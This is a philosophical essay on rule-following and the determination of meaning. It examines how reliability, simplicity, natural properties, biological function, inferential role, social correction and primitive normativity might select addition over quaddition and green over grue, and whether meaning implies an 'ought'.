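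Conee and Feldman mention in a note that a belief-forming process could start at the skin, inside the body, or at an external cause, and that none of their arguments depends on the choice. That is fair in a discussion of justification, where what the person believes is already settled. But in a theory of meaning, the choice of starting point determines what a word applies to.

If a word refers to whichever link in the causal chain is most reliably connected to its use, it gets the wrong referent. The closer a link is to the spoken word, the less can go wrong in between. A barn facade breaks the connection between barns and "barn" but not the one between the retinal image and "barn". By this test, Henry's word "barn" refers to the last event in his brain before his mouth moves, and he nearly always applies it correctly.

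A theorist cannot single out the right link in the causal chain just by finding the one that stays the same while the others vary. Henry says "barn" when he sees one from the front, from the side, at dusk or in snow. A barn is present every time, while the images on his retina have little in common. But if we list all the retinal images that would prompt the word, one of them is present every time too. To exclude the list, the theorist has to say that a barn is a more natural kind of thing than "image 1 or image 2 or image 3 ...". Dretske, Fodor and the American philosopher Ruth Millikan each tried to single out the right link by adding something to reliability, such as a biological function.

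Donald Davidson added a second person instead. If Henry's son looks at the same building from the other side of the road, father and son have different retinal images, and their causal chains meet at the barn. This rules out anything inside either head as the common cause, but not the carpenters who built the barn, since they are part of both chains. It also doesn't distinguish the barn from its visible surface if both observers stay on the road.

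### The parrot that says "red"

Brandom begins his explanation of what reliability leaves out by comparing a parrot with a person who reports the colours of things. Suppose a trainer teaches the parrot to squawk "That's red" whenever it sees something red, and it becomes as accurate as any human observer. Brandom holds that the person makes a claim and the parrot doesn't. He notes elsewhere that iron responds reliably to damp air by rusting, but nobody thinks it classifies the air as damp.

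The difference is that the person can use "red" in reasoning. She understands that if a thing is red, it is coloured and isn't green, and that its being scarlet is a reason for calling it red. Brandom (2015), in *Conceptual Content and Discursive Practice*, explains that to assert something is to undertake a commitment, which brings further commitments and which others can ask the speaker to justify. For example, a listener might think that all the yachts in the harbour are sloops. If a speaker claims that a certain yacht is in the harbour, the listener will take the speaker to be committed to its being a sloop, whether or not the speaker realises it. Without such consequences, Brandom says, an assertion would be idle, like a wheel that turns no other part of the mechanism.

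Brandom accepts that people can make some reports without inferring them from something else. A trained physicist can look at a cloud chamber, a device in which particles leave visible trails of vapour, and report a mu-meson as directly as other people report a barn. Her response depends on the vapour trail as much as on the particle. Brandom thinks she is talking about the particle because of what she takes to follow from her report. If somebody challenges her, she can retreat to the more cautious claim that there is a hooked trail, from which less follows.

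Henry is prepared to infer from "That's a barn" that the thing has an inside and that a farmer could keep hay in it. Those conclusions are true of barns and false of facades, retinal images and beams of light. His use of the word in reasoning therefore seems to settle which link in the causal chain the word "barn" refers to, which his reliability left open.

The parrot example is most convincing when applied to words and assertions. Dretske could agree that the parrot doesn't understand the word "red" but still hold that its visual system represents red things as red. Reiland's distinction between words and more basic representations allows for that position. Brandom's view of belief is more demanding. He accepts that a person can occasionally know something through a reliable process without being able to give reasons for it, but he doubts that we can make sense of a whole community of believers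 who could never give reasons for anything.

Zalabardo rejects Brandom's claim that this makes knowledge without adequate justification exceptional, because people often have a reason to offer that doesn't justify their belief. Someone may correctly believe that his neighbour is drinking water, and give as his reason that she never touches alcohol, when she drinks heavily. This is a fair criticism of Brandom's account of knowledge, but it doesn't affect the case of the parrot, which has no reasons to offer, good or bad.

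A harder question for Brandom is whether inference can select a pattern. Henry has drawn only finitely many conclusions from "That's a barn" and applied the word "inside" to only finitely many buildings. His inferences so far fit both the pattern of treating barns as having insides and a pattern that makes an exception for barns nobody has yet opened. If he is prepared to infer that *every* barn has an inside, the same question arises about his use of "every".

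## Simplicity, natural properties and biological function as ways to select a pattern

When behaviour, dispositions and inferences fit more than one pattern, a regularity theorist can still try to rank the patterns and disregard the contrived ones. The ranking must rest on some fact that is not itself a norm.

### The shortest description

The usual first suggestion is that the standard is the simplest pattern that fits Jones's sums, meaning the one with the shortest description. Quaddition has an exception that addition lacks, so its description seems bound to be longer.

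But a description has a length only in some language. Suppose one language has the sign + for addition. Another has no such sign, but has ⊕ for quaddition and ⊗ for its partner, the operation that supplies the sums quaddition leaves out. In the first language, addition is x + y, and quaddition is "x + y if x < 57 and y < 57, otherwise 5". In the second, quaddition is x ⊕ y, and addition is "x ⊕ y if x < 57 and y < 57, otherwise x ⊗ y". Counting each letter, sign, number and word as one symbol gives these lengths:

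| | Addition | Quaddition |
|---|---|---|
| Language with + | 3 | 13 |
| Language with ⊕ and ⊗ | 15 | 3 |

So simplicity selects addition in one language and quaddition in the other.

A theorem from the 1960s limits how much the choice of language can matter. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin each worked on the idea behind it, and it now goes by the name of the invariance theorem. Let A and B be programming languages that can each express every function a computer can compute, and let K_A(f) be the length of the shortest program for f in A. Then there is a number c, which depends on A and B but not on f, such that

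|K_A(f) − K_B(f)| ≤ c, for every such function f.

The proof uses an interpreter, written in A, that runs programs written in B. Putting the interpreter in front of the shortest B-program for f gives an A-program for f, so K_A(f) is at most K_B(f) plus the length of the interpreter. The same argument works in the other direction with an interpreter for A written in B, and c is the length of the longer interpreter.

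The theorem is useful when patterns differ greatly in complexity. If one pattern takes a million more symbols than another in language A, and c is ten thousand, it also takes more symbols in language B. But addition and quaddition differ by only about a dozen symbols, far less than the length of a typical interpreter, so which of them is shorter can depend on the language.

If the shortest program for addition in some language is 100 binary digits long, fewer than 2¹⁰¹ programs are as short or shorter, so addition is simpler than all but finitely many of its infinitely many rivals. Each rival that is at least as simple differs from addition for some pair of numbers, and Jones would eliminate it if he ever added that pair. If Jones lived forever and eventually added every pair, he would therefore reach a point after which addition was the simplest pattern that fitted his sums, whichever language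 the theorist had chosen at the start. But the real Jones leaves a finite record, and for any finite record there is a language in which some rival that fits it is simpler than addition.

One could let Jones's own brain determine the language in which descriptions are measured. His brain probably stores addition more easily than quaddition, and psychologists could look for evidence of this. But measuring the length of a description in Jones's brain requires that some state of his brain already count as a description of one function and not another. This requirement is not trivial, since the wiring of the 8-bit adder fitted two accounts of what it was supposed to compute.

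Kripke objected instead that simplicity normally helps people choose between hypotheses about some fact, whereas the sceptic denies that there is any fact about what Jones meant. A theorist can answer that meaning addition consists in addition's being the simplest pattern that fits, so simplicity isn't being used as evidence for what Jones meant. This answer is coherent, but it makes the choice of language matter even more, because that choice now determines what Jones means and not just what others should believe about him.

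### Entrenchment

Goodman, who invented grue, chose between vocabularies by their past use. In his terms, people *project* a predicate when they accept a generalisation that contains it after examining only some of the relevant cases. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" conflict over emeralds that nobody examines before 2030. People have projected "green" far more often than "grue", so "green" is better entrenched, and under Goodman's rules we should drop the hypothesis about grue.

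Bookkeepers have likewise used "plus" for centuries, while "quus" appears almost nowhere outside philosophy. But this shows only that the *word* "plus" is entrenched, because the bookkeepers' sums fit some quus-like function as well as they fit addition. Goodman held that the class of things a word applies to is what really becomes entrenched, which is how "green" and the French "vert" can share a history. If so, we need to know which function "plus" stood for before we can say which function is entrenched.

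This is not a criticism of Goodman's treatment of emeralds, since he took the meanings of both words for granted. His solution makes good inductive practice depend on what people have said in the past, which many philosophers found hard to accept. A theory of meaning could easily accept that dependence, because people with different linguistic histories do mean different things, but it can't assume that the words in the record of past use already have meanings.

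### Natural properties

The American philosopher David Lewis (1941–2001) proposed in 1983 that some properties are objectively more natural than others, regardless of people's vocabulary. *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* (Williams 2011) explains that he also needed this distinction for his account of laws of nature. On that account, the laws are the generalisations in the theory that best combines simplicity with information about the world. But suppose someone introduces a predicate F that applies to a thing just when physical theory T is true. Then "something is F" conveys everything in T in three words, and any theory can be made as simple as any other.

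Lewis's remedy was to measure simplicity in a single canonical language. Apart from logical signs, it contains only predicates for *perfectly natural* properties, and fundamental physics is the best guide to what those are. Other properties are less natural the longer their shortest definition in this language.

On Lewis's view, what words mean depends partly on how natural properties are. An interpretation of a language assigns things and properties to its words, and it should fit how people use whole sentences. Many interpretations fit equally well. For example, one can pair each object in the world with another, let every name refer to the partner of its usual bearer, and adjust the predicates to match. All sentences keep their truth conditions, although "that puffin" may now refer to a small furry creature in orbit around Alpha Centauri. Lewis held that interpretations also differ in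 *eligibility*, which is greater the more natural the properties they assign. The strange interpretation is less eligible because its predicates take longer to define.

Williams gives a less contrived example. Physicists now distinguish an object's rest mass from its relativistic mass, which increases with its speed. Newton's use of "mass" fits both about equally well, but we want to say that he was talking about rest mass, which physicists now call "mass". Eligibility could explain why.

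Lewis thought that quaddition loses to addition in the same way. He says that "quadding is worse by a disjunction" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). On his view, a person could still mean quaddition if she adopted it by stating the exception, just as the Gregorian reformers stated theirs about leap years. Only quaddition would then fit what she had said and done.

Boghossian objected that a notion of naturalness suited to similarity and laws of nature doesn't obviously apply to mathematical functions. Numbers have no mass or charge. A follower of Lewis could reply that addition has a shorter definition than quaddition in the canonical language, whose logical signs might include "not", "and", "every" and "=". Addition can be defined by the size of the group formed by combining any two separate groups, without using a particular number, but a definition of quaddition has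 to include both 57 and 5. With the logical signs, "there are at least two apples" becomes "there is an apple x and an apple y, and x ≠ y". Expressing "there are at least 57 apples" this way takes 57 letters and 57 × 56 ÷ 2 = 1,596 statements that one apple is not another. Even if there is a shorter way to express these numbers, the definition of quaddition will still be longer.

That answer is reasonable if the logical signs deserve their privileged place. But Lewis's grounds for calling charge natural concern causes, laws and resemblance, which don't explain why "and" should belong to the canonical language and a sign for quaddition should not. Williams notes that Ted Sider extended the natural/non-natural distinction to every category of expression, including the logical ones, but that this goes beyond Lewis's own resources.

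Another difficulty is how to weigh eligibility against fit. People used the word "jade" for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, long before a chemist distinguished them in 1863. If eligibility counts for a lot, the word always referred only to the mineral that was more common in the samples, and everyone who applied it to the other was wrong. If eligibility counts for less, the word referred to both. Lewis would say that the right balance is the one that produces the best theory. In 1975, before he introduced natural properties into the account, he admitted that facts about the meanings of individual words were "no more objective than our notion of a best grammar". Natural properties give him an objective measure of simplicity, but the balance between simplicity and fit still seems to come from our standards for evaluating theories.

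### Causes and the disjunction problem

Lewis ranked the things a word might stand for, while Dretske and Fodor hoped to select among them by looking at what causes speakers to use the word. According to Dretske, a signal carries the information that there is a cow only if, in the circumstances, it would not occur without one. Suppose a speaker says "cow" when she sees a cow, and also when she sees a horse on a dark night. Her word then carries only the information that there is *a cow or a horse on a dark night*, and if that is what it means, she has never misapplied it. Fodor called this the disjunction problem.

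Dretske answered that the meaning is fixed while the speaker is learning the word, when a teacher makes sure she responds only to cows. Fodor replied that if a horse had wandered past on a dark night during the lessons, she would have called it a "cow" then too. So even if no such horse appeared, she was learning to respond to horses on dark nights as well as to cows.

Fodor's own proposal was *asymmetric dependence*. Horses cause her to say "cow" only because cows do. If cows did not prompt the word, horses on dark nights would not prompt it either, but if she learnt to recognise horses in the dark, cows would still prompt it. The word therefore means *cow*, and she is mistaken when she applies it to a horse. The proposal also gives the right answer for Henry and the papier-mâché facades, which prompt him to say "barn" only because barns do.

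The theory is harder to apply to quaddition, because numbers don't cause anybody to say anything. Grue is a better test. The green things that have prompted "green" so far are exactly the grue things that have prompted it. If those things stopped prompting it, both connections would break, so neither connection depends one-sidedly on the other. Fodor could say that there is a law connecting the word with green things and none connecting it with grue things, but this again requires distinguishing natural properties from contrived ones.

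### The hoverfly and the quoverfly

Millikan (1990), in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, offers biological function as a direct answer to Kripke. Her main example is the male hoverfly, which hovers in one spot and darts after passing females. He doesn't chase a female from behind but flies to a point where he will meet her. Since females are all about the same size and fly at about the same speed, he can do this by responding only to a moving image on his retina. If the image is θ degrees off centre and moving at ω degrees per second, he turns by

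θ − ω/10 ± 180 degrees.

For an image 60 degrees off centre that moves at 100 degrees per second, this gives 60 − 10 − 180 = −130, a turn of 130 degrees away from the image. The fly presumably has no inner statement of this rule, but according to Millikan, conforming to it is one of his biological purposes, because his ancestors' conformity helps to explain why they reproduced and why he has the mechanism. Similarly, hearts have the purpose of pumping blood but not of making a thumping sound, although they have always done both.

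The bent alternative is the "quoverfly" rule. Suppose that no female's image has ever moved clockwise across a male's retina at between 500 and 510 degrees per second. Under the quoverfly rule, the male stays where he is when an image moves that way and turns as usual otherwise. This rule fits every successful pursuit in the history of the species. Millikan replies that no ancestor caught a female *because* he conformed to it. A detail is not part of an explanation if dropping it leaves the explanation just as strong. Millikan's example is her winter coat, which keeps her warm because it is fur-lined, not because it is fur-lined and red.

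This treatment of error improves on those that appeal to dispositions or reliability. If every hoverfly had a blind spot for images at those speeds, the quoverfly rule would fit all their dispositions, but their purpose would still be to turn. Something can also have a purpose it rarely fulfils, as sperm have the purpose of reaching an ovum though hardly any do. And hoverflies chase pebbles and distant birds very reliably, but these chases are mistakes because only the pursuit of females produced descendants.

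Humans did not evolve to do sums with a plus sign, so Millikan needs to explain how a creature can have a purpose that none of its ancestors had. A rat that falls ill after eating something will avoid that taste. If it falls ill after eating soap, it acquires the purpose of not eating what tastes like soap, even if no rat has ever eaten soap before. The new purpose follows from an old, general one together with the rat's experience. Millikan suggests that people similarly acquire the purpose of adding from very general purposes in forming concepts, together with ordinary schooling. But she leaves it to psychologists to say what the general purposes are, so she gives only the form of an explanation of why Jones means addition.

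### Rival descriptions of the same history

Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe an even stranger rule, under which the fly is supposed to destroy itself when an image moves at one of the speeds that have never occurred. The extra clause explains no ancestor's success, but neither does the part of the ordinary rule that covers those speeds, since no ancestor ever used it. The ordinary rule covers them without a separate clause, but what counts as a separate clause depends on the vocabulary used to state the rule. Millikan assumes that the quoverfly rule is objectively a more complicated version of the ordinary one, and acknowledges that this rests on a distinction between natural properties and artificial, grue-like ones. She adds that she set out to answer Kripke, not to defend "common-sense ontology". That is fair, but it means that function selects a pattern only if something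 like Lewis's ranking is already in place.

Some rival descriptions are natural. Catching a female helped a male to reproduce only if she was fertile, so the test of the winter coat leaves unclear whether his purpose is to catch females or to catch fertile females. If his purpose is to catch fertile females, chasing a sterile one is as much a mistake as chasing a pebble. Fodor raised a similar question about frogs, which snap at both flies and small dark pellets.

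This indeterminacy is tolerable for insects and frogs, since a theory can count responses to pebbles as mistakes without settling every case. It is less tolerable for words. A hunter's word for deer has presumably helped feed his family only when the deer were edible, but he can also use it to say that a deer is too diseased to eat. The word therefore does not mean *edible deer*, even though that is the property that best explains why having the word was useful.

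The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises another objection to appeals to simplicity and naturalness, which also applies to appeals to evolutionary history. Jones knows that "125" accords with what he means by "+" without inferring it from the evidence. If what he means depends on how natural a function is, or on what helped his ancestors, it is puzzling that he is an authority on it.

Millikan partly answers this in a footnote. If we all meant quaddition by "plus", then "plus" would also mean quaddition in the sentence "By 'plus' I mean plus", and the sentence would still be true. So Jones can't be wrong when he says it, however little he knows about evolution. But this doesn't explain how he knows that "125" is the right answer to "68 + 57". If he meant quaddition, "By 'plus' I mean plus" would still be true, but "125" would be wrong.

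### The regularity that explains the others

The British philosopher Paul Horwich, who developed his account in *Meaning* (1998), stays closer to a simple regularity theory. A speaker does many things with a word, and some regularities in its use explain the rest. Horwich identifies the word's meaning with the most basic of these, usually a tendency to accept certain sentences. For "+", the basic regularity might be that Jones accepts

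x + 0 = x and x + (y + 1) = (x + y) + 1.

This would explain, together with his ways of writing numbers, why he says "125", and with tiredness it would explain an occasional "115". Quaddition does not satisfy the second equation. If x and y are both 56, the right-hand side is 112 + 1 = 113, but the left-hand side is 56 quus 57, which is 5.

A sceptic will ask why Jones's acceptance of the equation covers all numbers and not only those he can grasp. Horwich replies that this demands too much, because one need not be able to read a word's extension off the fact that constitutes its meaning. On his view, it is enough that a certain use of "+" constitutes meaning addition, and "+" then applies to sums because that is what addition is. Critics have asked why this use should constitute meaning addition and not meaning some function that differs from it for inaccessible numbers. If the answer is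 that addition figures in the best explanation of what Jones does, then Horwich, like Millikan, needs a reason to prefer explanations that make no exception for those numbers.

### Patterns that people teach one another

The proposals so far could all apply to a solitary speaker. In *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-following*, Pettit begins with "humanoids", creatures who resemble us but do not yet follow rules, and argues that teaching and working together would lead them to start following them.

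Following Chaitin, he counts a set of things as patterned if one can present it more compactly than by listing its members. This excludes random sets but not quaddition, which takes one line to define. *Sensitization* selects among patterns. After pecking at a few triangular doors and finding food, a pigeon pecks at other triangular doors of different colours and sizes. Its brain groups them together without using a definition, and human brains group things too.

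Sensitization does not make the pigeon a rule-follower, since it cannot attend to triangularity and try to get it right. Pettit thinks acting together would change this. Humanoids who want to hunt a certain kind of animal with others have to think about the kind and not just the animal in front of them. Suppose they call such an animal a "tigroo". At this stage, two hunters who disagree over whether something is a tigroo might shrug and walk away, each following his own inclination.

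Teaching gives them a reason not to, because a teacher and a pupil assume that they are trying to track the same kind. If they disagree, they infer that something must have limited what one of them could see or distorted how he saw it. They then look for the best explanation of the disagreement, usually by checking how others respond. The standard for "tigroo" is then how the humanoids are sensitized to respond when nothing limits or distorts what they see.

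This improves on appeals to ideal conditions, which required a complete list of whatever might mislead a speaker. The humanoids don't need a list, because they discover hindrances one at a time by disagreeing. The philosopher Alexander Miller has suggested that Pettit's story may be circular, since it may presuppose the rule-following it is meant to explain. Pettit answers that the humanoids only have to be disposed to act as if there were a common pattern and hindrances, without having thought about either.

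That may answer the charge of circularity, but the dispositions are still finite. Pettit compares the humanoids to friends who know a route across a mountain park, although none of them could draw it. At each landmark they are disposed to go on to the next, and they correct one another when somebody strays. The friends can walk the whole route, but no group of people will ever work through every addition problem, so the functions that differ from addition only for inaccessible numbers fit the group's corrections as well as they fit Jones's sums.

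### Being answerable to a pattern

Kripke wanted one fact that would both single out addition and justify Jones in answering "125". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Merino-Rajme argues that even if Lewis's proposal singles out addition, it cannot justify Jones's answer.

Simplicity and naturalness can select a pattern without making anything answerable to it. Both favour a smooth curve through a planet's recorded positions over one that fits them equally well but swerves later, yet the planet would not be at fault if it swerved. If Jones is answerable to addition, this must be because of something that distinguishes him from a planet, and the simplicity and naturalness of addition do not distinguish him.

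Biological function comes closer, because it applies only to things that can fail. A crippled hoverfly that cannot turn still falls short of a standard. But the authority of this standard is odd, because an animal can be better off violating it. Millikan describes a rat that has acquired the purpose of avoiding corn but will starve unless it eats some. Eating the corn goes against one of the rat's biological purposes, yet it is the better thing for the rat to do. She argues that meaning to follow a rule is having the purpose of following it, so a person who breaks the rule fails by their own standard. Whether that is enough depends on what a mistake is. She also says that she will not look for anything before Jones's mind that justifies his answer, although many readers took Kripke to be asking for this.

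Unlike planets and hoverflies, Pettit's humanoids treat a disagreement as a sign that one of them has gone wrong, and correct themselves. This resembles Brandom's own view that norms depend on people's attitudes towards performances, but the resemblance comes from the humanoids' practice of correction, not from whatever made one pattern stand out to them.

Even a successful selector would therefore answer only the selection objection, not the normativity objection. A theorist who convinced Brandom that Jones's sums continue as addition rather than quaddition would still have to explain why Jones should cross out "115" after writing it.

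## Whether a mistake requires an "ought"

The normativity objection assumes that a speaker who means something by a word *ought* to use it in certain ways. Philosophers disagree about whether this "ought" follows from the conditions under which the word applies correctly.

### From correct application to obligation

Boghossian gave the best-known argument that it does in 1989. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* (2009), Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss call it "the simple argument":

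1. A speaker means green by "green".
2. So it is correct for her to apply "green" to a thing if and only if the thing is green.
3. So she ought to apply "green" to a thing if and only if the thing is green.

Applying the word here means saying of something that it is green, as opposed to asking whether it is.

As it stands, step 3 would oblige her to call every green thing "green". Nobody could do that in a lifetime, and people are presumably obliged to do only what they can do. Step 3 could instead be that she ought to apply the word *only if* the thing is green. But Krister Bykvist and Hattiangadi pointed out that, read literally, this means only that she has no obligation to call a blue thing "green". It doesn't follow that she ought not to, just as having no obligation to whistle doesn't mean she ought not to whistle.

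Whiting's *What is the Normativity of Meaning?* gives a version that avoids both problems. If "green" means green, a speaker ought *not* to apply it to a thing if and only if the thing is not green. Whiting takes this to be equivalent to the claim that she *may* apply it if and only if the thing is green. She can therefore say nothing about most green things without violating the norm.

Alan Millar proposed that a speaker ought either to use a word as the community does or to abandon the practice. Ginsborg (2011), in *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism about Rules*, replies that abandoning the practice seems to involve nothing more than using the word differently. If so, any use of the word would satisfy the obligation, and the pupil who was told to add 2 could satisfy it by writing 1004.

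### Correctness as a description

Anti-normativists accept step 2 but deny that any version of step 3 follows from it. Hattiangadi argued for this in 2006 and 2007, and Glüer and Wikforss argued in *Against Content Normativity* (2009) that the connection between the content of a thought and its correctness conditions is "normatively innocent". On their view, "correct" can be purely descriptive. Saying that "green" applies correctly to limes and not to tomatoes means that it is true of limes and false of tomatoes. This sorts the possible uses of the word into two groups, but it doesn't follow that anyone ought to choose one group over the other.

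We often call something correct without implying that anyone ought to do it. If a gambler picks the winner of a race by sticking a pin into the list of runners, his prediction is correct, but it doesn't follow that he ought to have made it. Desires also divide what happens into what satisfies them and what doesn't. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rule-following, smoking a Bolivar Number 3 satisfies a desire for that cigar and smoking a Café Crème does not. Nobody would infer that the person with the desire ought to smoke.

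Boghossian later admitted that he had underestimated this point. If Jones means addition by "+", he says something true only if he answers "125". But Boghossian no longer saw an obvious sense in which truth is a normative notion.

There is usually something wrong with calling a blue thing "green". Anti-normativists explain this by what speakers want. *The Normativity of Meaning* quotes Hattiangadi's comparison with the weather: a person ought to carry an umbrella in the rain, but a theory of rain does not have to account for that. The obligation comes from the person's wish to stay dry. Similarly, someone who wants a visitor to find the house with the green door ought to say "green" and not "blue". What she ought to say depends on what the words mean, but the "ought" comes from her wish to give him true directions.

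Claudine Verheggen objects that meaning differs from weather. Rain makes no difference to many of the things people want to do, but anyone who wants to say something meaningful has to use words that have correctness conditions. So facts about meaning always bear on how to carry out that intention. Glüer and Wikforss answer that a speaker may want to say something meaningful without caring whether it is correct. For example, a sound engineer who tests a microphone by saying "The door is green" needs a sentence, but it doesn't have to be true.

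### A lie about a blue door

Suppose a burglar asks a woman which house belongs to her neighbour, who is away. She knows the door is blue but says, "It's the one with the green door." She has applied "green" incorrectly, but the word still means green. If it had meant blue when she said it, she would have told the truth and the burglar would have found the house.

This case does not refute normativism on its own, since people can break a norm and still be subject to it. In *Normativity and correctness* (2008), Buleandra complains that Hattiangadi treats normativists, including Brandom, as if they thought one must speak truthfully to speak meaningfully, which they do not. Whiting says that the obligation is *pro tanto*, meaning that other considerations can outweigh it. He would say that the woman has a reason not to call a blue door "green" and a much better reason to protect her neighbour.

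Hattiangadi answers that even an obligation of this kind cannot give way to a mere desire. A man who has promised to help a friend move house isn't released from his promise just because he would rather stay in bed. But suppose a bored guest at a party says that his front door is green, knowing that it is blue, and neither he nor his listener cares whether the statement is true. According to Hattiangadi, the guest had no obligation to say otherwise. Whiting thinks the guest did violate an obligation, though not a serious one. Verheggen doubts that anybody has a *semantic* reason to criticise such a speaker, since he chose the word "green" because of what it means.

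The anti-normativists seem to be right about this. Someone who breaks a promise for a good reason usually still owes the other person an explanation. The woman owes the burglar nothing, and it is hard to find any other sign of the obligation she supposedly violated. There may well be a general duty not to deceive people, but it would also count against silently pointing at the wrong house, which misapplies no word, so that duty doesn't come from the meaning of "green".

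Some normativists look for the obligation in a different kind of mistake. In an example that Whiting discusses, Mike sees a female fox, takes it for a male cat and calls it a "vixen". What he says is true, but he seems to be misusing the word. Bekki sees a male cat, takes it for a female fox and also says "vixen". She says something false but uses the word in accordance with its meaning. On this view, speakers ought to use words as Bekki does. Whiting thinks normativists should not rely on this distinction. Glüer and Wikforss add that if a speaker regularly uses a word in the wrong way, we might conclude that it has a different meaning for him. If Mike always calls male cats "vixens", perhaps that is what he means by "vixen", in which case he hasn't misused it by his own standard. He has a reason to change if he wants other people to understand him, but that reason again depends on what he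 wants.

### Truth as a form of correctness

Normativists also reply that the purely descriptive reading leaves something out. Following Gideon Rosen, they distinguish being correct from having the feature that *makes* something correct. A pianist may play a certain sequence of notes, but it is a further claim that playing those notes is what makes a performance of the "Moonlight" Sonata correct. Likewise, even if "true of the door" is a plain description, it is a further claim that truth is what makes an application correct.

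Glüer and Wikforss answer that "correct" could be normative or descriptive in the further claim too. They also point out that both sides accept step 2, so a normative notion of correctness and a descriptive one would sort all uses of "green" the same way. To settle the dispute, a normativist would have to show that a theory of meaning has a use for the normative notion, and nobody can show that by consulting intuitions about the word "correct".

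Brandom thinks there is such work. He regards truth and rationality as forms of correctness, so in his view replacing "correct" with "true" does not remove norms. Whiting quotes him as saying that we appeal to meanings to explain "how one ought to deploy" words and sentences. Brandom's central question is when a speaker is entitled to assert something. When the woman tells the burglar that the door is green, she commits herself to its not being blue. She has no wish to speak truly, so her commitment doesn't depend on one.

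But the commitment seems to come from asserting, not from the meaning of "green". If she had asked "Is the door green?", the word would have meant the same thing, but she would not have committed herself to any colour. Glüer and Wikforss therefore distinguish rules of assertion from rules of meaning, and hold that assertion could have norms even if meaning is not normative.

Brandom would not accept this separation, because in his theory a word gets its meaning from its contribution to what people commit themselves to. He uses norms to explain meaning, whereas the simple argument derives a norm from meaning, so his theory could be true even if that argument fails. But he can't use his theory as a premise against the regularity theorist, who offers a rival explanation of meaning and has no reason yet to agree that truth involves an "ought".

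### The child who says "42"

Ginsborg agrees with the anti-normativists that the truth of a sentence does not imply that anyone ought to assert it. But she thinks there is a more basic kind of normativity that does not depend on meanings or rules.

Her example is a child who can recite the numerals into the hundreds and has just learnt to count by twos. The child learnt by copying others who said "2, 4, 6, 8", without being told to add 2 each time. When she gets to 40, she continues with "42", and somebody asks whether she should have said "43". She may be unable to say what 40 plus 2 is, and may have no idea what saying "42" after "40" has in common with saying "40" after "38". Still, the question will probably puzzle her, and she will insist that 42 comes next or "belongs" there.

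On Ginsborg's view, the child does regard "42" as appropriate to what she has said so far, but not because she thinks it conforms to a rule. Ginsborg calls this *primitive normativity*. A child who sorts green toys into a box may similarly feel that a green spoon belongs with them before she has the concept green. If she had to grasp the rule first, she could not come to grasp it by sorting the toys.

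The child also differs from a trained parrot, although their responses have the same kind of explanation. Suppose all the green things a trainer uses to teach a parrot the word "green" are opaque and inedible. The parrot will usually still say "green" when it sees a green apple or a translucent green cup. Its training also fits the pattern of saying "green" only for green things that are opaque and inedible, and its innate tendencies determine which pattern it continues. Ginsborg thinks innate tendencies likewise explain why the child says "42". Unlike the child, the parrot does not regard its response as appropriate.

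Ginsborg then modifies the dispositional theory of meaning. Jones means addition by "+" if he is disposed to answer with the sum and, whenever he does so, to regard his answer as appropriate given his earlier uses of "+". Salt that fails to dissolve in water has not made a mistake, because salt doesn't regard anything as appropriate. But if Jones forgets to carry and writes "115", he has not done what he is disposed to regard as appropriate, and Ginsborg thinks this is enough to make his answer a mistake.

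A sceptic can ask why the child regards "42" as appropriate and not as "quappropriate", a gerrymandered alternative. Ginsborg replies that the concept of appropriateness is special because we don't seem to acquire it by extrapolating from examples of how people use a word. Reiland thinks this needs more argument and suggests that Ginsborg might appeal to an innate concept with an evolutionary history.

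Lies are also difficult for Ginsborg. The woman who says "green" of a blue door uses the word with its usual meaning, but she is not exercising her disposition to say "green" of green things, and she does not take the word to fit the door. Ginsborg could say that the woman keeps her disposition while lying, as a glass stays fragile when nobody drops it, but would still have to explain what connects this utterance with that disposition. Reiland discusses a similar deception and concludes that Ginsborg's account works best for conceptual thought and for continuing a series, where one cannot deliberately misuse anything.

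### Whether a sense of fit selects a pattern

On Ginsborg's account, the child takes "42" to be appropriate *because* her natural dispositions lead her to say it, so her sense of fit does not determine how she continues the series. A child disposed to say "43" could be just as certain that 43 belonged there. The sense of fit therefore accompanies whatever pattern the dispositions have selected, and if they leave several patterns open, it does too. Jones has no disposition to work out a sum with inaccessibly large numbers, and he has no sense of what answer would fit it either. Ginsborg relies on other replies to the finitude objection, and Miller argues in *Rule-Following, Meaning, and Primitive Normativity* (2019) that her response is inadequate.

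She also makes the stronger claim that "42" really is appropriate and "43" is not. Suppose Jones has come to mean quaddition without realising it. He answers "5" to "68 + 57", and this is correct given what he means. Ginsborg holds that, given his earlier answers, he still ought, in the primitive sense, to have said "125". If she is right, a finite stretch of behaviour does favour one continuation over the others.

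A shared intuition supports this claim, and Ginsborg tests it on a hard case. She notes that an online encyclopedia of integer sequences lists 637 sequences that contain 2, 4, 6, 8. One consists of the numbers just before and after each Mersenne prime (a prime that is one less than a power of 2, such as 3, 7, 31 or 127), so it continues 30, 32, 126, 128. If a child continued 2, 4, 6, 8 in this way and insisted that it was right, we would probably think her a mathematical genius. But Ginsborg says that the child would owe us an explanation, whereas a child who said "10" would not. Ginsborg also denies that the intuition of the child who says "43" is on a par with ours, even though no neutral principle could settle the disagreement.

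This describes well how adults treat children who are learning to count, but it does not give the regularity theorist the feature he needs, one that selects a single pattern and can be described without normative words. Ginsborg says that primitive appropriateness is irreducibly normative. Even on her own account, it also does not select what a speaker means. Jones can unknowingly mean quaddition because of his dispositions, even though "125" is the appropriate answer.

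### What is left of Brandom's argument

If the anti-normativists are right, the normativity objection does not apply to theories of meaning. Suppose a theorist found a non-normative feature that made "green" true of green things and not of grue ones. He would then have explained which uses of the word are correct, and there would be no further "ought" to explain. He would still have to say why regular use gives a word something to be true of, when regularly leaving a station by the north exit does not make that action true of anything. But that question is about representation, and the answer need not mention obligations. Premise 5 of Brandom's argument, that to privilege a regularity is to say that people ought to continue it, would be false.

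The selection objection remains because it does not depend on an "ought". If nothing selects green over grue, there is no fact about whether "green" is true of an emerald first examined in 2031. A theory of meaning must also allow for false statements. Glüer and Wikforss treat this as a separate problem from normativity, and it is just as serious if truth is purely descriptive. If Smith forgets to carry and answers "28" to "19 + 19", a theory that counts his answer as true is wrong, whether or not he ought to have said "38".

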